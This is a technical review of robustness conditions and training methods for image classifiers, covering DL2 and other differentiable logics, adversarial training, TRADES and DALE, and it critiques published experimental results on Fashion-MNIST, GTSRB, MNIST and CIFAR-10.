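Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness. If a network has Lipschitz constant L in the ε-ball around an image, its output changes by at most L times as much as its input. The input changes by at most ε within the ball, so the output changes by at most εL, and the network satisfies standard robustness there with δ = εL.

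Casadio and colleagues set L to 10 and epsilon to 0.1, so their Lipschitz condition limits the output's movement to 1, while their standard condition allows 10. If a network trained for Lipschitz robustness is more robust than one trained for standard robustness, the reason could be the tighter limit rather than the form of the condition.

Standard robustness doesn't imply Lipschitz robustness, because it doesn't limit how suddenly the output changes. An output that jumps by 1 when the input moves by 0.001 can satisfy standard robustness with δ = 1, but Lipschitz robustness would require an L of at least 1,000. Networks made of linear steps and ReLUs (the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero) always have some finite L, but it may be too large to be useful.

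Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if the threshold is a probability of at least 0.5. With a threshold of 0.52, the other classes share less than 0.48, so none of them can have the highest probability. With a threshold of 0.4, the correct class could have 0.42 and another class 0.45, so the network would choose the wrong class. Classification robustness does not imply strong classification robustness at either threshold, because among ten classes the correct one can have the highest probability with only 0.3.

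The implication also holds only if the scores are probabilities. In the 2026 experiments by Flinkow and colleagues, the threshold applies to raw scores, and a raw score of 0.8 passes a threshold of 0.7 even if another class scores 5. They therefore describe plain classification robustness as the stronger of the two. The networks that Casadio and colleagues trained have no softmax either, so a class that passes a threshold of 0.52 would not necessarily have the highest score.

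Neither standard nor Lipschitz robustness implies classification robustness, and classification robustness implies neither of them. Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with an untidy digit that a network classifies as a 7 with 51% probability and a 9 with 49%. If a perturbation lowers the probability of a 7 to 49%, the output barely changes, so standard robustness holds, but the predicted class becomes 9. If another perturbation raises it from 51% to 91%, the predicted class stays the same, so classification robustness holds, but the output changes a lot.

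For confident predictions, standard robustness does guarantee classification robustness. If no class's probability moves by more than δ, the gap between two classes shrinks by at most 2δ, so the correct class stays ahead if it leads by more than 2δ. With δ = 0.05, this covers a digit predicted at 85%, but not necessarily one predicted at 51%, since the runner-up could be at 49%.

Casadio and colleagues believe standard robustness gives the right result in both uncertain cases, and they recommend avoiding the two classification conditions where possible. That seems right if people read the output as a measure of confidence. But if a system acts on the predicted class alone, only the small change alters its behaviour.

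Their other argument against the classification conditions is stronger. If the balls around images of a 7 and a 9 overlap, the two conditions contradict each other, because no network can classify a point in the overlap as both digits. Standard robustness does not have this problem, because a network can change its output gradually between the two images.

### What adversarial training aims at

Casadio and colleagues match each training method to a condition and assign standard robustness to adversarial training. The usual version of adversarial training doesn't fit this condition, because its loss doesn't use the network's output on the original image. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label on the perturbed image.

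A network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 on every image is useless, but it satisfies standard robustness. Its adversarial training loss is 2.3, so training would push it away from this solution. Keeping the loss below 0.65 throughout the ball is the same as keeping p, the probability of the correct class, above 0.52. Ordinary adversarial training therefore optimizes for strong classification robustness, though without a fixed threshold.

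DL2's version of that condition is nearly the same objective. For numerical stability, Fischer and colleagues compare logarithms of probabilities. With a threshold of 0.52, the constraint loss is then

max(ln 0.52 − ln p, 0) = max(cross-entropy − 0.65, 0).

This is the adversarial training loss minus a constant, with a floor at zero. For this condition, the main differences from adversarial training are that more confidence no longer lowers the constraint loss once p passes 0.52, and that DL2 searches differently.

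TRADES comes much closer to standard robustness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived it by splitting a network's error under attack into two parts. Natural error counts the images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation. Boundary error counts the images that it classifies correctly but that have a decision boundary within reach. TRADES has a term for each part:

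cross-entropy on the original image + β × the maximum over the ball of KL(output on the original, output on the perturbed image).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For distributions p and q, it is the sum over the classes of pᵢ × ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero only if p and q are identical. The *SORA* experiments on CIFAR-10 set β to 6, as TRADES's inventors recommend. *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization* (2021) gives the objectives of ordinary adversarial training and TRADES in the same notation. The true label appears in the perturbed term of ordinary adversarial training but only in the unperturbed term of TRADES.

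The table shows both losses applied to the uncertain digit and to a clearer one that starts at 85%, under the assumptions that only 7 and 9 have any probability and that δ is 0.05.

| Probability of the correct class | Classification robustness | Standard robustness | Adversarial training loss | TRADES penalty, β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% to 83% | Holds | Holds | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 85% to 45% | Fails | Fails | 0.80 | 2.07 |
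| 51% to 49% | Fails | Holds | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| 51% to 91% | Holds | Fails | 0.09 | 3.21 |

The TRADES penalty is large exactly where standard robustness fails, so the claim by Casadio and colleagues is roughly right for TRADES. It is wrong for standard PGD training, because the adversarial training loss is large where classification robustness fails.

TRADES still differs from a constraint loss for standard robustness because it penalises every change in the output, however small, while the constraint loss is zero for changes up to the tolerance δ. The cross-entropy on the original image prevents the network from minimising the penalty by giving every image the same output. An entry based on TRADES won a 2018 competition on adversarial attacks and defences for images, which had about 2,000 submissions.

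### DL2's reported results

Fischer and colleagues trained networks with and without a constraint loss and then attacked the networks. The table gives some of their results for conditions that cover a whole region.

| Condition | Dataset | Ordinary accuracy, without and with DL2 | Constraint security, without and with DL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong classification robustness | CIFAR-10 | 92.18%, 92.18% | 0%, 99.95% |
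| Lipschitz robustness | CIFAR-10 | 92.11%, 92.05% | 0%, 99.55% |
| Lipschitz robustness | Fashion-MNIST | 92.79%, 81.10% | 0%, 98.64% |
| Similar classes score higher (truck above dog for a car) | CIFAR-10 | 91.89%, 88.99% | 50.47%, 99.42% |

The first row is very surprising because it would mean almost complete robustness on CIFAR-10 with no loss of ordinary accuracy. It is even more surprising given the epsilon listed in the appendix, 0.3 (about 76/255), which is more than nine times the usual 8/255. The best network on RobustBench, developed with years of further research and far more computation, reaches 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255.

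This result appears to contradict the network's ordinary accuracy. The condition requires the correct class to have a high probability at every point of the ball, including the original image, so a network can satisfy it on at most as many test images as it classifies correctly. This network classified 92.18% correctly. If both figures refer to the same test images and their true labels, at least 7.8% of the images violate the condition even without perturbation. The same contradiction appears on Fashion-MNIST, where constraint security was 99.91% and ordinary accuracy was 92.93%.

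The threshold is also unclear. Fischer and colleagues write that the logarithm of the probability must exceed a value they list as 0.52. The logarithm of a probability cannot be above zero, so they presumably meant a probability of 0.52. On CIFAR-10 they used only 7 PGD steps, which is a weak attack for such a large ball. The 99.95% is best read as evidence that their particular search stopped finding violations.

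The Lipschitz results don't have this inconsistency, because the Lipschitz condition ignores the label. But they rest on an even shorter search of 5 steps on CIFAR-10, so they are also weak evidence.

Fischer and colleagues say that training with conditions over a region takes roughly ten times as long as ordinary training. For strong classification robustness on CIFAR-10, one pass through the data took 419 seconds instead of 41. On Fashion-MNIST it took 38 times as long as ordinary training, and on MNIST 61 times, because the search there used 50 PGD steps. Almost all of the extra time comes from the search. Conditions that only compare images already in the training set need no search, and training with them took about twice as long as ordinary training.

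DL2 also had some of its more convincing successes with such conditions. In one experiment, only 20% of the CIFAR-100 training images had labels, and the network was trained on the unlabelled images to give each of 20 groups of classes either almost all or almost none of the total probability. The share of test images that satisfied this condition rose from 74.80% to 90.85%, and accuracy rose from 45.20% to 47.40%.

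In one experiment, a network learned to compute distances in a graph using only logical rules, such as "neighbouring points differ by at most 1". Its mean squared error was 0.103, close to the 0.090 of a network trained on the correct answers. Adversarial training cannot do this because its loss needs a label.

### Searches that stall once the condition holds

A constraint loss with a floor at zero can stall the search that training depends on. Suppose the constraint allows the output to move by at most 10, and PGD starts at a point where it has moved by 3. The constraint loss is max(3 − 10, 0) = 0, and it stays at zero for small steps in any direction. The gradient is therefore zero, so PGD stays at that point even if the output moves by 14 somewhere else in the ball.

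DL2's own search avoids this problem by minimising the loss of the negated condition. At the same starting point that loss is 10 − 3 = 7, and gradient descent increases the movement. The search stops when the movement passes 10 and the loss reaches zero.

As a result, the search returns a point that only just violates the condition, perhaps with a movement of 10.4, where the constraint loss is 0.4. The worst point in the ball might have a loss of 4 and would be more useful for training. For strong classification robustness, DL2's search can stop as soon as the correct class's probability falls to 0.52, while the network still predicts that class.

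Using the plain difference, movement − 10, as the search objective solves both problems, because it has a gradient on both sides of the limit. Adversarial training already works this way, since cross-entropy keeps rising as the correct class's probability falls and reaches its minimum only when that probability is 1.

Experiments by Flinkow and colleagues in 2026 show that attacks using a clipped loss can greatly overstate a network's constraint security. They trained small networks for strong classification robustness, using either DL2's clipped loss or the unclipped difference. They attacked each network twice, once by maximising the loss it had trained on and once by maximising the unclipped loss. On MNIST with epsilon at 0.1, the DL2 networks had 100% constraint security under the clipped-loss attack and 62.7% under the unclipped-loss attack. On Fashion-MNIST with epsilon at 0.2, the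 figures were 100% and 39.4%. Networks trained on the unclipped loss scored 100% on both datasets.

The experiment isolates the effect of the floor well, because the condition is a single comparison with no "and" or "or". But without the floor, the search always has a gradient, and the weight updates keep raising the correct class's score after it passes the threshold, which builds a safety margin. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects. It also maximised the constraint loss in every case, so it didn't test DL2's original search, which uses the negated condition.

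### Other differentiable logics

DL2 is one of several differentiable logics, which differ mainly in how they combine conditions. Fuzzy logics, which predate machine learning, give every statement a degree of truth between 0 (false) and 1 (true). Signal temporal logic (STL) describes how the signals of a physical system behave over time, and in 2020 Varnai and Dimarogonas adapted its scoring rules to gradient-based learning. Flinkow and colleagues proposed Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL) in 2026.

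In the table, a and b are the values of the two parts. They are degrees of truth in the fuzzy logics, and losses in DL2 and QLL.

| Logic | Values | "A and B" | Behaviour of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel (fuzzy) | 0 to 1 | min(a, b) | Only the less true part receives any |
| Łukasiewicz (fuzzy) | 0 to 1 | max(a + b − 1, 0) | Zero if a + b is below 1 |
| Product (fuzzy) | 0 to 1 | a × b | Very small if both parts are nearly false |
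| DL2 | 0 upwards, 0 is true | a + b | Zero for a part that holds |
| STL | Any number, the sign gives the truth | A combination with exponential weights | Favours the most violated part, sometimes in a distorted direction |
| QLL | Any number, 0 or less is true | (1/p) × ln(e^(pa) + e^(pb)) | Never zero, largest for the most violated part |

Łukasiewicz's rule for conjunction is reasonable as logic but can work badly in training. If two statements that should both be true each have a truth value of 0.2, their conjunction has the value 0. A small increase in either truth value leaves the conjunction at 0, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent can't start.

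Gödel's rule gives "0.1 and 0.2" the same value as "0.1 and 1.0", so improving the second part doesn't raise the value of the whole. An improvement in any part should improve the whole, a property Varnai and Dimarogonas call shadow-lifting.

They also proved that no rule for "and" can combine shadow-lifting with two other natural properties: "A and A" has the same value as "A", and the grouping of three or more parts doesn't affect the result. DL2 counts a repeated condition twice, STL's result depends on the grouping, and Gödel's minimum lacks shadow-lifting. In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to compare DL2, STL and four fuzzy logics. They found that none has every property that logicians and engineers want.

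QLL is a compromise between DL2 and a true maximum. Its "and" is a smooth version of the maximum, and the parameter p controls how closely it follows the true one. Suppose two parts of a constraint have losses of 3 and 1. DL2 gives both parts the same gradient, while a true maximum gives all of it to the part with the larger loss. With p = 1, QLL gives about 88% to that part and 12% to the other. If both parts hold, with values of −3 and −1, DL2 has no gradient, but QLL still directs most of its gradient to the part closer to failing.

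Because of the smoothing, QLL's sign is guaranteed to be correct only in the limit of large p. For two equal values, the smooth version is off by (ln 2)/p, or 0.14 at p = 5. At that setting, two conditions that each hold by a margin of 0.05 count as a violation when joined by "and", which only makes training stricter. The more serious error occurs with "or", where two conditions that each fail by 0.05 count as satisfied. DL2's loss never produces either error.

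Flinkow and colleagues also compared the logics on conditions with several parts. The table shows constraint security under two attacks, one that maximises the network's own training loss and one that maximises the QLL loss. The clothing condition requires the network to score an item of clothing higher for its own class than for any kind of footwear, and the reverse for footwear. The STL networks use a sharpness setting of 5.

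| Condition | Logic in training | Attack on own loss | Attack on QLL loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness, MNIST, ε = 0.2 | Gödel | 94.7% | 0.3% |
| Classification robustness, MNIST, ε = 0.2 | Łukasiewicz | 92.3% | 0.2% |
| Classification robustness, MNIST, ε = 0.2 | DL2 | 70.4% | 23.1% |
| Clothing and footwear, Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1 | DL2 | 99.8% | 61.8% |
| Clothing and footwear, Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1 | STL | 99.8% | 56.2% |

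Under attacks on their own loss, networks trained with QLL at p = 5 scored 67.7% on classification robustness and 99.0% on the clothing condition. QLL would be the worst choice for both conditions based on the first column, but it is clearly the best based on the second. Formal verification results, which don't depend on any logic's gradients, also support choosing QLL.

The fuzzy logics fail most severely. The Gödel networks appear 94.7% secure, but an attack with better gradients succeeds on nearly every image. This resembles gradient masking in adversarial training, except that the uninformative gradients come from the loss rather than the network. An engineer who trains with a constraint loss should therefore use a different loss to attack the trained network.

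Removing the floor at zero isn't enough when a condition has several parts. STL's values have no such floor, but attacks on its loss still missed many violations of the clothing condition. STL's rule for "and" also fails when one part is exactly zero, which happens whenever a formula compares the correct class with itself.

QLL showed its advantage in experiments on very small networks, whose two convolutional layers have 4 and 8 channels. Flinkow and colleagues call these experiments purely demonstrative, and they can't say how much of the gain comes from QLL's unlimited range of values and how much from its smooth maximum.

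Fuzzy logics can do much better than DL2 when the condition is applied without a search. In their 2023 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on rules such as "if the network gives car a probability of at least 10%, then truck scores at least as high as dog", applied only to the training images. The rules held on 48.65% of test images without a constraint loss, 52.21% with DL2, and 90.74% with a variant of one fuzzy-logic definition of "if". Ordinary accuracy stayed between 78% and 79%.

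One possible reason is that DL2 turns "if A then B" into a product. If the network gives car 15% and dog leads truck by 0.05, the loss is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, which hardly affects training. Flinkow and colleagues think a poorly chosen weight for the constraint loss is a more likely reason.

### Choosing the weight

The weight of the constraint loss can matter more than the logic. In the 2023 comparison, a badly chosen weight could make a logic that should perform poorly beat one that should perform well. Flinkow and colleagues tried 15 weights between 0 and 10 for every combination of dataset, condition and logic. The results didn't rise or fall steadily with the weight, and short training runs didn't predict the best weight for long ones. The researchers consider such a search to require too much computation for real applications.

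In their 2026 experiments, they instead used a formula that sets the weight during training so that the gradient of the constraint loss is half as large as that of the prediction loss. This makes logics with different scales more comparable, but the factor of one half is still arbitrary.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (2021), let the engineer set a target instead of a weight. Their method, called DALE, makes the network as robust as possible while keeping its average loss on unaltered images at or below a value ρ. The constraint here concerns ordinary performance, and the robust loss is the quantity to minimise. The objective is

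robust loss + ν × (average loss on unaltered images − ρ),

where the program adjusts the weight ν after each pass through the data:

new ν = max(ν + step size × (average loss on unaltered images − ρ), 0).

If the loss on unaltered images is above the target ρ, the weight ν rises and those images count for more in the next pass. Once the loss is below the target, ν falls, which shifts the emphasis towards robustness. For example, with ρ = 0.8, a step size of 0.1 and a current loss of 1.3, ν rises by 0.1 × (1.3 − 0.8) = 0.05. In the training run that Robey and colleagues plot, ν rose for several passes until the network met the target, and then declined.

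DALE also changes the search for perturbations. Robey and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, minimising the worst-case loss is equivalent to minimising the average loss over a suitable distribution of perturbations. The best distribution gives zero probability to perturbations whose loss is below a cutoff and gives the others a probability proportional to how far their loss exceeds it. As the cutoff approaches the maximum loss, the distribution concentrates on the worst perturbations.

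The right cutoff is hard to compute, so DALE sets it to zero and makes each perturbation's probability proportional to its loss. It draws samples by Langevin sampling, a method that combines gradient steps with random noise. Each step is

δ ← project[δ + η × sign(gradient of ln(loss) + √(2ηT) × noise)].

Here η is the step size and T controls the amount of noise, which comes from a Laplace distribution. When T is zero, this is exactly a PGD step, because taking the logarithm doesn't change the gradient's sign. With noise, the logarithm matters because the gradient of ln(loss) is the ordinary gradient divided by the loss, so noise has more influence where the loss is already high. The search can then move among many harmful perturbations instead of settling on one.

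The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with epsilon at 8/255. The last two rows use DALE's sampling with a fixed weight.

| Training | Unaltered images | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% |
| DALE, ρ = 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| DALE, ρ = 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| DALE, ρ = 1.0 | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| Fixed ν = 0.2 | 86.8% | 49.3% |
| Fixed ν = 1.0 | 84.5% | 45.8% |

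Robey and colleagues conclude that DALE's strong results depend on adjusting the weight during training. Their results only partly support this. A fixed weight of 0.2 beat DALE with ρ = 0.5 on both measures. No fixed weight reached 50% accuracy under attack, but robustness was still improving as the weight fell to 0.1, the smallest they tried. Much of DALE's gain over PGD and TRADES may therefore come from the sampling. They also tested only against PGD attacks, which can overestimate robustness.

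Automatic adjustment is still useful because a target loss is easier to interpret than a weight. Robey and colleagues also prove that, under assumptions about the network's flexibility and the amount of data, some solution nearly meets the target on new images. With a fixed weight, the usual theory bounds only the sum of the two losses, so the sum could be low even when ordinary accuracy is poor.

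## The direct comparison on images

In *Property-driven Training* (2021), Casadio, Daggitt and colleagues trained networks with all three families of methods and gave them the same tests. This is the first version of the paper that distinguishes the four robustness conditions, and a revised version appeared in 2022 at CAV, a verification conference. According to the first version, nobody had compared data augmentation with constraint-based training before.

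Adversarial training and constraint losses clearly beat data augmentation in this study. The reason is less clear because the methods differed in several ways at once. Later experiments that change one thing at a time suggest that most of the difference comes from the gradient search.

### The set-up

The researchers used two sets of greyscale images. Fashion-MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of clothing in ten classes, each image 28 by 28 pixels. The other set came from GTSRB, a German collection of traffic-sign photographs. They kept ten of its classes, which left 12,660 training images and 4,170 test images, and cropped the photographs to 48 by 48 pixels.

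The network was small, with one hidden layer of 100 units and one output layer. Its raw scores could run from −100 to 100. It had no softmax step, because verifiers such as Marabou can't handle one. Every network trained for 100 passes through the data, with epsilon at 0.1 and distance measured by the largest change to any pixel. The training methods were:

- ordinary training with cross-entropy, as the baseline
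- data augmentation, which added two images from the ball around each original, chosen either uniformly at random or with FGSM
- adversarial training, which used only images perturbed by PGD
- constraint-based training, which added 0.2 times a DL2 loss, at a point chosen by PGD, to the cross-entropy on the original image
- a control that worked like constraint-based training but used cross-entropy at the PGD point instead of a DL2 loss.

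The constraint losses covered standard robustness (delta of 10), Lipschitz robustness (L of 10) and strong classification robustness (threshold of 0.52).

### Accuracy on unaltered images

| Training | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.2% | 92.4% |
| Augmentation, uniform | 88.6% | 92.8% |
| Augmentation, FGSM | 88.8% | 94.5% |
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 83.5% |
| Cross-entropy control | 87.6% | 92.4% |
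| Standard robustness loss | 88.2% | 93.3% |
| Strong classification loss | 88.1% | 91.9% |
| Lipschitz loss | 86.6% | 93.1% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on clothing and by 8.9 points on traffic signs. The 11-point drop mentioned in the paper is relative to the FGSM-augmented network rather than the baseline. The standard robustness loss did not lower accuracy on either dataset.

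Most of the other differences are too small to interpret. The choice of test images alone gives an accuracy near 92% a margin of error of about 0.8 points with 4,170 images and about 0.6 points with 10,000. The fall to 83.5% is much larger than either margin.

### Random tests and attacks

Random testing was almost useless for comparing the networks because Casadio and colleagues found constraint accuracy of 100% for standard robustness and more than 98% for strong classification robustness. Such high scores are expected in a space with 784 or more dimensions. They put the details in an online repository and concentrated on attacks.

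They ran PGD attacks on each condition separately and plotted constraint security against attack size. The paper has graphs but no table of these results, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than how much they differ.

Under attacks on standard robustness, adversarial training did best, closely followed by training with the standard robustness loss. The augmented networks did worst and were even less robust than the baseline, which the researchers call surprising. They report the same trend for attacks on the other conditions. FGSM augmentation did better than uniform augmentation.

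Augmentation may have done poorly partly because its networks produced larger raw scores. Doubling every raw score changes no prediction but doubles the distance the output moves, which makes it harder to keep that distance within a limit of 10. Cross-entropy rewards larger scores on images that the network already classifies correctly. Augmentation also tripled the number of images in each pass, so over 100 passes the augmented networks had about three times as many weight updates in which their scores could grow. But larger scores can explain only part of the result, because they shouldn't make it harder for the correct class to stay above a threshold of 0.52, and the augmented networks did badly on that condition too.

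The effect of augmentation also depended on the size of the network. It made the small network less robust than ordinary training did, but it made an 18-layer network more robust. The methods ranked in the same order in both networks, with augmentation the least effective.

### Which condition protects against which attack

The study also tested whether training for one condition protects against attacks on another. In the appendix to the revised version, adversarial training performed best against attacks on standard robustness and on strong classification robustness, with training with the Lipschitz loss just behind. Only the Lipschitz-trained network showed any robustness to attacks on the Lipschitz condition, which was the hardest condition for every network.

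Casadio and colleagues predicted that Lipschitz training would protect against attacks on standard robustness, because the Lipschitz condition is logically stronger. The Lipschitz-trained network did beat the one trained for standard robustness on both conditions. But the Lipschitz condition was also ten times as strict about movement, and the study didn't test a standard robustness loss with an equally tight limit.

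The strong classification loss did not improve standard robustness. The paper attributes this to the fact that neither condition implies the other. A simpler explanation is that 0.52 is a very low threshold for raw scores on a scale from −100 to 100, so the loss was probably zero most of the time and had little effect on the weights.

Adversarial training gave the best protection against attacks that measure how far the output moves, even though its loss uses only the correct label and never compares two outputs. This doesn't fit the idea that a network mainly becomes robust in the sense described by the loss it was trained with.

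### Verified results

The revised version adds results from a verifier. To keep the computation manageable, the researchers used networks with 30 hidden units instead of 100 and checked 200 images. The Lipschitz-trained network for Fashion-MNIST satisfied standard robustness on 100% of the images but classification robustness on only 34%.

The difference arises because standard robustness, with a delta of 10, allows each score to move by up to 10. Suppose the correct class scores 6 and its closest rival scores 4. If a perturbation lowers the correct class's score by 1.5 and raises the rival's by 1.5, the rival leads by 5.5 to 4.5 and the predicted class changes, although both movements are far below the limit. The limit guarantees that the predicted class stays the same only if the correct class leads by more than 20, and training that discourages movement probably also keeps the scores close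 together.

This is a serious problem for the attack results too, because many of them measure standard robustness. A network can score perfectly on that measure even when an attacker can change its answer on two images out of three.

With 200 images, the 34% has a margin of error of about 7 points, and the 100% is consistent with a true rate as low as 98.5%, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference between the two conditions. However, the verified results can't be used to rank the three families, because they don't cover networks trained with augmentation or adversarial training.

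### What else differed between the methods

Casadio and colleagues conclude that training with constraints defends against attacks better than data augmentation, regardless of the robustness condition. That seems fair for these particular networks, but the table shows that the constraint itself may not have caused the difference.

| Training | Perturbed images per original | Point selection | Loss at those points | Weight on original and on perturbed images |
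|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 2, chosen once | Uniform or FGSM | Cross-entropy | 1 and 2 |
| Adversarial training | 1 per pass, chosen afresh | PGD | Cross-entropy | 0 and 1 |
| Cross-entropy control | 1 per pass, chosen afresh | PGD | Cross-entropy | 1 and 0.2 |
| Constraint losses | 1 per pass, chosen afresh | PGD | DL2 loss | 1 and 0.2 |

Constraint training and uniform augmentation differ in every column. Over 100 passes, the constraint-trained network was trained on up to 100 different perturbations of each image, all chosen to exploit its weights at the time, while the augmented network was trained on the same two perturbations 100 times. FGSM augmentation chooses its points in a way that is closer to constraint training, but a stored FGSM image becomes much less effective as the weights change.

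The random tests make the search look especially important. The finished networks satisfied standard robustness at 100% of random points, and DL2's loss is zero wherever its condition holds, so the standard robustness loss at random points would have had no effect by the end of training. It might have had some effect earlier, but for the finished networks, only a search could find points where the loss was above zero.

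The paper suggests that each family of methods could use the others' ways of choosing points, but the experiments cover only some of these combinations. They include augmentation with FGSM, but no constraint loss at random points.

### Pairs that differ in one respect

Comparing uniform and FGSM augmentation is more informative than the overall ranking because the two differ only in how the program picks the two extra images. FGSM did better under attack, so gradients helped even when the program stored the perturbed images.

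Adversarial training and the cross-entropy control use the same search and the same loss, and differ only in their loss weights. On traffic signs, adversarial training reached 83.5% ordinary accuracy and the control reached 92.4%. The 8.9-point difference therefore came from training only on perturbed images, not from using cross-entropy on them. Training with the standard robustness loss gave 9.8 points more accuracy than adversarial training, but the control gained 8.9 of those points without any constraint. On Fashion-MNIST, the control gained 2.5 of the 3.1 points.

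An engineer who wants to keep ordinary accuracy could therefore give the original images more weight in adversarial training, but would lose some robustness. The study tested only two settings, with the original and adversarial images weighted 1 and 0.2 or 0 and 1, so its results don't show whether the standard robustness loss does better than adversarial training with weights in between.

The control also allows a comparison of losses, because it used the same search and nominal weight as the standard robustness loss. The standard loss generally did better under attack. Casadio and colleagues cautiously conclude that DL2's loss performs comparably to cross-entropy. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two losses have different scales. If a perturbation moves the output by 30, the constraint loss is 20 and adds 4 to the total. If it lowers the probability of the correct class to 10%,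 cross-entropy is 2.3 and adds 0.46. The comparison is also uneven because the test measured the condition that one of the two networks had trained for.

### One run or several

Casadio and colleagues mention no repeated runs, random seeds or standard deviations. They say they didn't observe the instability that earlier work found in constraint-based training, but detecting variation between runs requires repeating them.

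It can be very large. Flinkow and colleagues trained every network in their 2026 experiments with five random seeds. Ordinary accuracy hardly depended on the seed, with standard deviations of about 0.2 to 1.7 points on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Constraint security was another matter:

| Network | Average constraint security | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| DL2, classification robustness, MNIST | 70.4% | 34.0 points |
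| STL, classification robustness, MNIST | 68.5% | 34.9 points |
| QLL, classification robustness, MNIST | 67.7% | 4.0 points |
| Ordinary, strong classification robustness, MNIST | 19.3% | 18.1 points |
| Ordinary, clothing and footwear, Fashion-MNIST | 35.8% | 11.1 points |

With a standard deviation of 34 points, one DL2 run could easily look almost fully secure and the next mostly insecure. These networks were very small too, so the figures are a good reason to be cautious about the 2021 study. Its ranking of uniform augmentation against adversarial training probably holds, because it appeared on two datasets and in a much deeper network, and later work agrees with it. The narrow gap between adversarial training and the standard robustness loss could well be due to chance.

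### Changing only the search

The 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues compares random noise with PGD and removes most confounds. Both methods train on one perturbed copy of each image in place of the original, with cross-entropy, the same epsilon of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and the same training schedule. They differ only in how they choose the perturbation and how much computation that takes. A ResNet-18 trained with uniform noise had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 46.34% for one trained with PGD.

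The same thing happened with five pre-trained vision transformers, ranging from DeiT-Tiny (5 million parameters) to ViT-Large (307 million). Each cell in the table gives accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Network | Uniform noise | PGD | TRADES | Output-distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 95.58%, 0% | 77.80%, 42.71% | 78.94%, 43.68% | 72.03%, 42.52% |
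| DeiT-Small | 96.69%, 0% | 86.16%, 41.90% | 81.66%, 46.49% | 80.63%, 47.25% |
| ViT-Small | 94.76%, 0% | 82.62%, 38.49% | 76.97%, 42.23% | 74.54%, 43.63% |
| ViT-Base | 98.04%, 0% | 87.38%, 42.62% | 83.99%, 46.95% | 77.45%, 44.97% |
| ViT-Large | 98.04%, 0% | 87.85%, 43.05% | 85.35%, 46.89% | 83.55%, 47.54% |

Random noise remained ineffective with a larger network, even though a deeper network had helped augmentation in the study by Casadio and colleagues. The findings are compatible because an improvement under a PGD attack on small greyscale images may disappear under AutoAttack on colour photographs.

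Using a gradient search matters much more than which one is used. AT-PR, a method in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, finds five adversarial examples per image with PGD and trains on the one surrounded by the largest region of other adversarial examples. On the ResNet-18, AT-PR gave 86.35% accuracy on unaltered images and 44.01% under AutoAttack, compared with 83.83% and 46.34% for PGD. AT-PR also took more than five times as long as PGD.

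### Changing only the loss

The last column of the transformer table gives results for clean logit pairing. Its loss is cross-entropy on the original image plus the squared distance between the network's output probabilities on the original and perturbed images. The perturbed images come from the same search as in PGD training. This loss is close to a constraint loss for standard robustness with a delta of zero, so the method offers the closest thing to a comparison between adversarial training and constraint training on colour photographs.

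On the ResNet-18, training with this penalty gave 49.05% accuracy under AutoAttack, 2.7 points more than PGD training, but ordinary accuracy fell by 2.4 points. On the transformers, the change under AutoAttack ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 5.4, and ordinary accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points. These differences under AutoAttack are useful but small compared with the roughly 40 points between PGD training and random noise.

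Zhang and colleagues also built a method, KL-PGD, to separate the search from the loss. It searches for the largest KL divergence, as TRADES does, but trains with ordinary cross-entropy on the perturbed image.

| Training, ResNet-18 | What the search raises | Training loss | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy on the perturbed image | 83.83% | 46.34% |
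| KL-PGD | KL divergence | Cross-entropy on the perturbed image | 87.55% | 44.77% |
| TRADES | KL divergence | Cross-entropy on the original, plus 6 × KL divergence | 83.34% | 48.99% |

Replacing the KL-PGD loss with the TRADES loss, while keeping the same search, raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 4.2 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by the same amount. Switching the search from cross-entropy to KL divergence, while keeping the same loss, raised ordinary accuracy by 3.7 points and lowered accuracy under attack by 1.6 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that searching with KL divergence is more effective, but that depends on how much weight one gives to ordinary accuracy. KL-PGD beat PGD on both measures for two of the five transformers, but was worse on both for the largest one.

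The loss also seemed to affect overfitting. Under PGD-20, the PGD-trained ResNet-18 was 25.0 points more accurate on its training images than on test images, compared with gaps of 16.1 points for TRADES and 15.3 for clean logit pairing. Zhang and colleagues explain the smaller gaps with a theorem suggesting that a penalty on output changes can make training smoother. But their own KL-PGD result fits this explanation poorly, because KL-PGD has no such penalty and its gap was only 14.6 points.

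They report one value per network, without standard deviations. This omission matters for differences of two or three points, but hardly for a 40-point difference that recurs in six networks.

### Constraint losses with the same search

Experiments with logical constraints show that the loss can matter much more than this. Flinkow and colleagues also trained the classifier with two constraint losses and the same PGD-based search in their 2025 MNIST experiment on standard robustness (epsilon 0.3, delta 0.05).

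| Measure | Ordinary training | DL2 loss | Fuzzy-logic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 99.30% | 96.96% | 86.27% |
| Constraint accuracy | 85.64% | 98.08% | 99.15% |
| Constraint security | 0.49% | 92.38% | 92.18% |

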